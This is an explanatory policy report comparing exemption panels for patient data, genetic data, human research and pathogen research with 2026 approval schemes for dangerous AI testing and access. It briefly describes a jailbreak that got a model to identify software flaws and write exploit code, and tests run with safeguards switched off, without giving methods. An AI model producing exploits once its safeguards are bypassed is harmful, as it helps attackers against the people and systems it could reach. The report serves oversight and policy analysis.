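# Expert exemption panels for high-risk AI testing

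## What an expert exemption panel is and where panels are used

An expert exemption panel is a standing committee of specialists, often with some lay members, that considers individual requests to do something the rules otherwise forbid. Some panels make the decision themselves, while others advise the minister, agency or company that does. An exemption allows a named applicant to do a specified thing that the rule still forbids to everyone else. Governments and research funders have used similar committees for decades to control experiments on people, research on dangerous pathogens, and access to medical records and genetic data.

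Tests of AI models raise a similar problem. Developers and governments want to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or nobody controlled them, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a pathogen. Finding out can involve switching off the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop people from using it for harm) and then asking it to do harmful tasks as well as it can. A high-risk AI test is a test that could itself do serious harm. If a model without safeguards attacks a practice target on a badly isolated network, it may reach computers outside the test, and a test of whether it can design a pathogen may leave the tester with a design. Most AI tests carry no such danger. The term is unrelated to the "high-risk AI system" of the EU's AI Act, a legal category that covers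 uses such as screening job applicants.

An expert exemption panel makes it possible to forbid high-risk AI tests in general while still allowing some of them. A total ban would prevent people from learning what the models can do, but without any rule, each tester would decide alone whether the risk was acceptable.

### The parts of a panel, and the alternatives

An exemption system begins with a default prohibition. If no rule forbids the activity, a committee can still comment on it, but the applicant is free to ignore the comments. An application for an exemption covers a particular person or institution, a purpose and a set of precautions. Experts assess the application and give advice. The deciding authority, which may be the panel itself, then approves or rejects it, normally attaching conditions to an approval. The permission has an end date, or at least a review date, since the case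 for it may weaken.

Licensing by fixed standards can look much like an exemption panel to an applicant. The US controls on "select agents" (a government list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants) are mostly licensing of this kind. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred certain "restricted persons" from possessing the agents and added registration and background checks, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An official checks the applicant against requirements written in advance. Certain experiments also need prior review, but for the most part nobody judges whether a particular project is worth the risk.

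A class exemption lets everyone who meets stated criteria carry out the exempted activity without applying. For example, Regulation 3 of *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002*, which apply in England and Wales, lets health service staff, and public officials who work in disease surveillance, use confidential patient records to track and control outbreaks without asking a committee first.

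Finally, under a plain ban, there is no point in applying for an exemption. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". This roughly means experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society.

A panel makes sense when nobody can specify in advance which requests should be approved. If the requests worth approving share a feature that an official can check, a licence or a class exemption is quicker and probably treats people more evenly. If no request is worth approving, a ban is enough. Panels cause delay and give a few people a good deal of discretion.

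### Patient records in England and Wales

Doctors and hospitals owe patients a duty of confidentiality under the common law, which judges have built up through cases, so they cannot normally share identifiable records without consent. But some health service work and some medical research needs such records because anonymous data will not do and asking every patient is impractical. In its guide *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, the Health Research Authority, the English body that oversees health research, gives this as the reason for a legal exception. The exception rests on section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 and on the 2002 Regulations. Under regulation 4, anything a person needs to do to process records in line with the regulations is lawful "despite any obligation of confidence".

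The applicant is whoever wants the records, for example a university, a hospital or a disease registry. The adviser is the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a statutory committee of professionals and lay people. The Health Research Authority decides on medical research, the health secretary on other medical purposes, and NHS England on releases of data from its own national collections. The Authority may not approve an application for research until a research ethics committee has approved the study.

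In the research cases, the group's advice largely determines the decision. The Health Research Authority's *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002*, a procedure document named after the regulations, gives the Authority's Director of Policy three working days to respond to the advice, which arrives as a draft decision letter. A director who is inclined to disagree on a matter within the group's remit must send the case back for reconsideration. If the disagreement remains, the reasons are recorded in the group's published minutes. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *Full CAG Minutes 22 September 2022* (2022) reports one set of decisions, in which the Authority and the senior civil servant who decides for the health secretary both followed the group's advice on the previous month's applications.

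In England, an exemption covers a specific purpose as well as a specific applicant. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2025) gives an example. The University of Oxford already had permission to use a national collection of colorectal cancer records for research. It had to apply again to use the same records and data flows for audits and service evaluation, and this time the health secretary would decide. The chair and three lay members considered Oxford's answers to the group's earlier questions and advised support, on condition that no confidential records move until the group had approved a plan and draft materials for telling patients.

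The regulations set no expiry date for an approval, but whoever holds the records must review the need for them at least every 12 months. Failing to do so can bring a civil penalty of up to £5,000.

### Genetic data in the United States

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and health data from study participants. A data access committee controls each sensitive dataset, and only people with approval can use it.

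NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires applicants to be permanent employees at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Students and postdoctoral fellows may work on an approved project but cannot apply for one. An official of the applicant's institution must co-sign the request before the committee sees it. Federal employees then review the request and authorise access, according to a notice from NIH (2025) on its controlled repositories. NIH therefore combines functions that England divides between an advisory group and a deciding authority.

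The committee mainly checks whether the proposed research fits the limits on the dataset, which come from what the participants agreed to. It can also ask for more information if it fears the research could harm a group, for example through stigma. It approves the request, rejects it with a reason, or returns it for revision.

Approval lasts one year, and the researcher can apply to renew it. Under NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement, users may work only on the project they described, may not try to identify participants or share the data with outsiders, and must report a security breach within 24 hours. NIH can cut off access at any time if they break the terms. Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in "countries of concern", regardless of the quality of their research.

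### Research on people

A researcher who wants to run a study on people usually needs approval first from a research ethics board, which is called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK. The board's members are the experts, so it has no separate adviser.

In the United States, regulations known as the Common Rule govern studies that most federal agencies fund or conduct. Under these rules, a review board, often part of the researcher's own university or hospital, can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The institution's leaders may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not allow one that it has refused. In England, the Health Research Authority sets up or recognises the committees that review health research, which puts some distance between the committee and the researcher's employer.

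Some other panels require applicants to have an ethics board's approval, as in the English rule on patient records. In the US, some dbGaP datasets require a local board's approval, and an inadequate approval letter is the first item in NIH's list of common reasons for rejecting a request. One project may therefore have to wait for approval from two committees that consider different questions. For English patient records, an ethics board considers whether the study treats its participants properly, while the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers whether the public interest justifies using the records without patients' consent.

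### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

The United States began by overseeing dangerous pathogen research without prohibiting it. In 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on dual-use research, meaning research intended to do good whose results or materials could also be used to cause serious harm. The board's best-known case, as the National Academies describe it, showed that the government had no power to enforce the board's advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended against publishing two papers on bird flu viruses with enhanced transmission unless the authors removed parts of the methods. In March 2012, after receiving more information, the board voted to recommend publishing revised versions, by 12 to 6 for one of the papers. A new charter the next month ended the board's role in reviewing specific experiments.

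A 2012 policy had federal funders look for seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and agree a risk mitigation plan with the researcher where one was necessary. A 2014 policy required each research institution to do such reviews through a local committee, the institutional review entity. Guidance in January 2017 recommended that agencies review work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. Apart from a pause in funding for certain experiments that began in October 2014, these policies aimed to monitor the research and manage its risks. A funder could withhold money from a project, but no standing rule banned any type of experiment.

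The July 2026 policy replaced all of these, along with a 2024 successor, and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could lead to one of the banned outcomes, can get federal money only after a series of reviews.

The lead researcher must first attest in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and the institutional review entity (at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest) write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If a funding agency is considering the proposal, they also prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The agency sends these to a single independent third-party review body that serves the whole federal government. That body makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides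 whether to fund the proposal. The institutional review entity then checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The policy relies heavily on researchers classifying their own work honestly, so the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. The ban covers only federally funded research. The policy strongly encourages institutions that do such research without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern.

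NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a late July notice, kept all flagged projects on hold until NIH had its own requirements in place. Congress has considered a stronger body. Two bills from March 2025 would create an independent board that itself approves federal funding for high-risk life sciences research, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

### What a yes does

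The four systems share most of their machinery, but their approvals do quite different things.

| System | What the rule forbids | Who advises | Who decides | What a yes does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records, England and Wales | Using identifiable records without consent | Confidentiality Advisory Group | Health Research Authority, health secretary or NHS England | Lifts the duty of confidentiality for one applicant and purpose |
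| Genetic data, dbGaP | Using closed datasets without approval | Data access committee | The same committee | Confirms that the project fits the participants' consent |
| Research on people, US and UK | Starting a study without approval | Research ethics board | The same board | Confirms that the study meets ethical standards |
| Dangerous pathogens, US, 2026 | Federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research | Institutional review entity, then the single review body | Funding agency | Confirms that the project falls outside the ban |

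Only the English system grants exemptions in the strict sense. Its deciding authority sets aside the duty of confidentiality on the records, which the applicant's plan would otherwise breach. A dbGaP committee cannot set aside participants' consent, so a conflict with the limits on a dataset is a reason to reject a project.

The 2026 American review body cannot grant exemptions either, and scientists have nobody else to ask for permission to do a banned experiment with federal money, however good their reason. The body's task is to make sure that a project does not meet the definition of banned research. The risk mitigation plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiments outside that definition, and the U.S. government states that it is not a plan for carrying out dangerous work. An expedited review, for declared emergencies and matters critical to national security, gives an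 answer in 30 days but cannot grant an exemption from the ban.

In practice the ban may be less strict than this. Research meets the definition only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote calls for weighing those consequences against the research's contribution to medical countermeasures. Applying the definition can therefore involve some of the same weighing of benefit against harm that is central to an exemption decision. The review body could reach much the same result as an exemption by finding that a valuable project falls outside the ban, and outsiders would find this harder to notice.

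The designer of an AI testing panel has to choose between these models. Under the English model, the panel must be willing to call a test dangerous and still recommend it. Under the American model, the panel only has to find that the test is not of the forbidden kind. Committees can sign that finding more easily, but the American model leaves no lawful way to run a test meant to show the dangerous behaviour.

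### Four yardsticks

Panels can fail by being slow, erratic, biased or secretive, and each failing has a corresponding measure.

Throughput is how many applications a panel settles in a period and how long each one takes. The Health Research Authority measures the share of applications that get a decision letter within a target time, which is 60 days from receipt for a new application and 30 days for an amendment or a case with a precedent. This measure leaves out the time an applicant spends preparing the papers, which may be longer than the review, so a fair comparison between panels would have to include preparation time.

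Consistency is the degree to which similar applications get the same decision, whether from different panels or from one panel over time. The cleanest way to measure it is to give the same applications to two panels, without telling either what the other decided, and count how often they agree. The 2026 American policy provides a weaker check, in which the White House science office may review a sample of studies to see whether the funding agencies apply the policy consistently. High agreement does not guarantee good judgement, since two panels can make the same mistake.

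Capture occurs when a panel's decisions are steered towards the interests of applicants, a profession or politicians and away from the public's. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because a captured panel and a panel with very good applicants will both approve nearly everything. One workable test is to compare the approval rate of applicants who share an employer, funder or co-author with a panel member against that of similar applicants with no such tie. A gap would need explaining but would not prove capture, since well-connected applicants may write better applications. Outsiders can run this test only if they know who the members are and what their interests are.

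Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about what a panel decided and why. It can be measured by sampling decisions and counting those for which the public can find out who applied, for what purpose, what the decision was and on what grounds. The English group should do well on this measure because its minutes contain the advice, the conditions and any departure from the advice by the deciding authority. For dbGaP, NIH posts the researcher's name and a description of each approved use, but this gives no information about refusals.

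The American review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations but may leave out anything that could compromise national security or laboratory safety. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a panel's records can contain information hazards, true information whose release could help someone do harm. A panel for AI tests would often have this problem, since an exact account of how a tester got a model to produce something dangerous would also show others how to do it.

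## Who permits dangerous AI tests and access today

At the end of 2026, AI companies mostly decide for themselves who may use their models for dangerous work. The US government overrode one company's decisions for part of June, and the UK and the EU have each passed legislation on a narrow kind of test.

A developer usually doesn't need anyone's permission to test its own model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 announcement, describes tests of the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with cybersecurity safeguards off, and mentions no outside approval. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government vetting of the most powerful new models, but the vetting is voluntary, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

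Most existing approval processes control what outsiders can do with a model. They still matter for testing, because a security firm that gets a model with loosened safeguards and tells it to break into a client's network is running something close to a high-risk test.

### Anthropic's invited partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic's page for the scheme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain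 critical software.

The scheme was invite-only, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Nobody applied in the ordinary sense, so there was no waiting time to measure, and an organisation that Anthropic left out had no refusal to appeal.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It said it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were reportedly among those given access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*,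 2026).

That is a sensible criterion, but it's hard for an outsider to apply because Anthropic did not publish its estimates or the names of organisations it considered and passed over. Anthropic also has an obvious conflict of interest, because launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But they also run much of the world's software, so an independent panel might well have picked them first.

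The bigger problem was scale, because a committee that reads applications one by one could not keep up with the expected demand. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations in two months, and in the same June announcement it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Part of Anthropic's answer was to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. From August, customers on its Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code. They received a list of flaws and suggested patches but could not instruct the model directly, so they could not ask it for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes the worst risk to direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the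 model. In effect this is a class exemption, since any customer on the right plan qualifies.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

From mid-April, security professionals whom Anthropic had not invited could apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened safeguards only on less capable models. On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models. The rules below come from the company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December.

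Defense Access is for defensive work such as analysing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic checks an individual applicant's photo ID or an organisation's registration, asks what the work is, and requires organisations to attest to basic account security. It aims to reply in two days.

Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems and the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply. A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such as staff certifications or a redacted test report. An established testing firm may need only one recognised credential in its own name. Up to 75 people can use the access. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks but warns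 that high demand is making reviews take longer.

Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every case in depth with the US government and sets no target time. Access is limited to 25 users.

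The lowest tier is therefore close to licensing by fixed standards, while the top tier is much closer to an exemption panel. Reviewers at the top tier consider whether a particular applicant needs the more dangerous permission, much as reviewers under the English rules on patient records consider whether anonymous data would be enough. The government also reviews top-tier applications, although Anthropic does not explain whether the government can veto them or only comment on them.

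Approval at any tier covers an organisation's work on its own systems. It needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients. Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

An applicant who fails can keep any lower tier it qualified for and can reapply after seven days. The guide describes no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

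In October the guide also listed reasons Anthropic might refuse an organisation: the nature of its work, difficulty verifying who it was, and the risk that a government might compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December the guide no longer included this list, but it gave applicants much more detail on what evidence to submit.

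The guide gives no numbers for applications, approvals or refusals. The response targets have also changed since October, when Anthropic aimed to answer everyone within seven business days. One early applicant, writing in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), describes being blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. This single case dates from the first weeks, when the programme offered less, so it is weak evidence of how long a Red Team applicant would wait now.

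In the October change, members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access, the top tier, with no new approval for current models, while new applicants face the joint review with the government. This is a practical way to avoid interrupting security work at 200 organisations, but it means that two similar power companies could hold the same permission on quite different evidence, depending on whether Anthropic invited one of them in the spring.

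Biology has its own access program, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers a Mythos model with safeguards meant for professional research, while safeguards in other fields stay on. In September Anthropic reported that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, without giving a number. By November *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a newer model, invited life sciences researchers to apply. Anthropic has been much less specific about this program than about cybersecurity access. Neither announcement gives a target time, a list of acceptable evidence or a route of appeal.

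### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has its own programme for verified defenders, called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026 it restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to them, according to AppSec Santa. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, puts the number of verified defenders in the thousands. Neither source is first-hand or reports how many people were refused, so the figure is only a rough indication that OpenAI chose to verify many more people than Anthropic did in the spring.

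OpenAI publishes its application form and contract for access in biology. Organisations can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research purpose must fit the institution's mission. The contract requires the organisation to describe its controls against misuse by its own staff, such as background checks and a named person who monitors access. An approved organisation may do only the work in its application and must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours, the same limit that NIH sets for security breaches.

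OpenAI decides who gets access, and its form sets no target time for a decision. The contract lets OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund, also at its sole discretion, and describes no appeal. It also makes most customers cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a misuse of their access. The older panels' rules contain nothing like this last term, which gives institutions a strong reason to police their own researchers but might also deter small laboratories that could do useful work.

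This route covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations that want its most capable biology models must request access to GPT-Rosalind separately. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further scheme for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Under that scheme, OpenAI considers governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. Neither the form nor the scheme's description gives the number of admissions or refusals.

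Both companies sell the access they approve, so each has a financial reason to accept applicants. Anthropic, for example, charges $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million tokens the model writes. But a company would also bear much of the blame for a disaster, which gives it a reason to refuse small or unfamiliar applicants and keep large, well-known ones. Outsiders can't tell which incentive is stronger because they don't have figures on who gets turned down.

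### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

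The letter arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. It "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied, but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new models. It also argued that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set by statute.

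Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order blocked a product used all over the world because of an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. However, Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, and the government's evidence is not public.

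The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June the government removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

It is unclear who drew up the list of trusted partners, or how. Anthropic wrote that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the government's approval, so the government at least had the final say. Anthropic did not say whether it had proposed the names. The department did not say how many organisations were chosen or by what criteria, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026). Anthropic described the group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's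 permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, citing the news site Semafor, reports that the group has more than 100 members, including large companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, so perhaps half remained without access, including the foreign ones.

For those two weeks the United States had most of the parts of an exemption system: a prohibition, a named set of permitted users and a deciding authority. It had no application form, no published test and no adviser whose opinion was public. Anthropic negotiated in place of an appeal, and Wingrove and Metz report that Tom Brown, one of its founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials. A university laboratory probably couldn't get such a meeting, but Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation above $900 billion.

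By the time of the June order, Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk. Nothing published shows that the dispute influenced the order, but because the reasons were secret, outsiders could not rule it out. A panel's written advice can help address such suspicions.

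The best argument for what the government did is that waiting 60 days for a committee would have been reckless if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared. But the government could have both an emergency power to stop access and a panel that reviews the stop afterwards and decides who should get access back first. Someone evidently needed to make that decision here, because the order also cut off parts of the National Security Agency, whose staff had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in the government's own networks, according to reports that GovConWire cites.

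The Commerce Department lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and disclose malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring licensing back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

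The government continued to influence access after the order ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when other Glasswing partners could return, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations while those talks continued. OpenAI was under no order, but at the administration's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios reports that both companies disliked this case-by-case approach and wanted a fixed process.

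Anthropic has since proposed a framework that could supply the missing test. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would have scored low on the first measure, according to Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, all of which have a commercial interest in where the threshold for government action is set.

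### Britain's defence for testing image generators

The UK has the clearest legal exemption for dangerous AI tests, and it concerns sexual images. Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in Britain even when a computer generated them, so a developer risked committing the crime by testing whether its model would produce them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes this material, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse images in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

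The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. It provides for a legal defence for testers authorised by a minister. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, from when the Home Office tabled the clauses, explains how this should work. The defence covers tests of whether a technology can produce sexual images of children, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who did not consent. Authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the minister can also authorise government staff.

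The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulations can make it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. They can also set fees to recover the cost of authorising and monitoring testers. The memorandum sets no deadline for a decision and mentions no appeal, so a refused applicant would presumably have to seek judicial review.

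Parliament must approve the regulations in draft but has no say over individual authorisations. The Home Office defends this by arguing that naming testers and setting technical conditions is an administrative task, and that new authorisations must come quickly to avoid gaps in testing. This is a fair argument against putting each application before Parliament, but a weaker one against taking expert advice, which the English patient-records system does within a target time.

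In its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government promised to bring together a group of specialists in AI and child safety. The group would help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support the researchers who have to look at them. It would advise on the general conditions for testing, but the press release gives it no role in judging who should be allowed to test.

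The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not protect testers by itself. The defence depends on testing regulations, and it is unclear whether ministers have made them. In August 2026 the official text of the Act still marked some of its provisions as not in force. A developer would be unwise to rely on the defence until it can see the regulations and has its own authorisation.

This has the same structure as the English model for patient records, because the minister permits one named tester to do what would otherwise be a serious crime. It is therefore a better precedent for AI testing than the American pathogen rules. But it applies to only one type of harm, and would not cover tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

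### Approval by silence in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a permission system for a different kind of test. Article 60 lets companies test their "high-risk AI systems", as the Act defines them, on real people before putting them on sale. They can do this outside an official "sandbox", a supervised testing scheme.

The company must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. Recital 141 of the EU AI Act, which explains the purpose of the rules, lists the other safeguards. The company must generally register the test in an EU database and get participants' informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement work. It must have competent people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

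Under the text adopted in 2024, the authority has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't, the test counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence, in which case the company must wait for an actual authorisation. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the 30-day rule may have changed.

Approval by silence gives applicants certainty and makes the regulator bear the consequences of delay. This may be reasonable for the tests Article 60 covers, because people can correct an unfair ranking of job applicants once they notice it. It would be a poor rule for tests of dangerous capabilities. An understaffed regulator would approve the hardest applications by default, since those take longest to read, and nobody can take back a published pathogen design. A panel for these tests could keep the deadline but send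 overdue cases to a more senior decision-maker instead of approving them.

Article 60 does not require a company to get permission before testing a general model for dangerous capabilities in its own laboratory. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

### The gates against the four yardsticks

The table compares the gates on throughput, consistency, capture and transparency.

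| Gate | Throughput | Consistency | Capture | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations in two months, by invitation | Broad criterion; members later kept access without a new review | Anthropic chose; some partners resell its models | Launch partners named; estimates and rejected candidates unpublished |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Targets of two days and two weeks, none for the top tier; no published results | Detailed evidence lists in the middle tier, wide discretion at the top | Anthropic sells what it approves; government joins top-tier reviews | Requirements public; numbers, refusals and reviewers not |
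| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | No published target or count | No published evidence list | Anthropic sells what it approves; government is a partner | Little beyond its existence and purpose |
| OpenAI's biology access | No published target or count | Broad list of acceptable purposes; OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI sells what it approves | Form and contract public; decisions not |
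| US export controls, June 2026 | 14 days to partial access, 18 to lifting | No test published in advance | Settled in private talks between officials and executives | Department gave no criteria or number |
| UK testing defence | No deadline in the memorandum | Depends on the regulations | Minister decides; testers may include the developers of the models | Regulations go to Parliament, authorisations do not |
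| EU Article 60 | 30 days, then usually approval by silence | Each country's authority decides separately | Public authority decides; silence favours the applicant | Registration in an EU database, with exceptions |

On paper, the companies' strong point is speed. Their two-day target for a basic permission compares well with the 60 days the English health authority allows itself for a new application. But much of the companies' work is checking identity and credentials, whereas the English group has to judge the merits of each case. Anthropic gives no target for Specialized Access, where its task is more like the English group's.

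None of these approval processes relies on a standing outside panel. US officials give an outside opinion in Anthropic's top-tier reviews, but their names and reasoning are not public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but the evaluators assess the companies' models and conduct and do not vote on applicants. If the British expert group keeps to the task in the press release, it will write safety rules for testers, and the minister will choose the testers.

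Anthropic came close to this idea in April, when it wrote that an independent body that brought together private and public organisations might be the best home for Glasswing's work in the medium term. Six months later, it moved Glasswing's members into its own verification programme.

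## Deciding which AI tests need permission

A panel can only judge the applications it receives, so its designer first has to choose a trigger, the rule for when people must apply. If the trigger is too narrow, dangerous tests go ahead without review, but if it is too broad, the panel spends its time on harmless tests and people start looking for ways to avoid applying.

A rule can require permission for every test of a listed pathogen or AI model. It can cover tests that could lead to a particular outcome, such as a break-in at a real company. It can set a measured threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train the model. Or it can require applicants to declare whether their own test is dangerous. Most real rules combine these methods, and nearly all depend on the applicant's declaration at some point, because the applicant knows the most about the test.

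Rules based on lists are the easiest to follow. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that lists of pathogens set clear boundaries, but argue that they adapt badly to new technology and can give people a false sense of security. They want evaluators of biological AI models to look for dangerous capabilities, whichever pathogen is involved, and would keep lists for uses such as controlling access to whole organisms. A list of AI models would probably go out of date even faster. Anthropic alone announced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, and two of the models in this year's testing accidents were internal versions that no outsider could have put on a list.

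Thresholds based on training computation are easy to check, but computation is only a rough proxy for danger. The figure is also the same whether a tester leaves a model's safeguards on or switches them off. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations. Developers of genomic models have since passed that threshold, according to Pannu and colleagues, and the government revoked the order in January 2025.

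A threshold based on what the model can do would be more accurate, but it is partly circular. Developers test a model before release because they don't yet know what it can do, so they can't use the result to decide whether the test needed permission. They could instead use the previous model's scores, which works as long as the new model isn't much more capable.

### Seven outcomes in place of a list

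The July 2026 US policy on pathogen research is the most useful case to study, because it replaced a list of pathogens with a description of outcomes. It covers any microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing. Work on one of these counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

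1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. altering which hosts or tissues it infects;
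6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantial harm to an area such as public health, agriculture or the economy. Its example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly.

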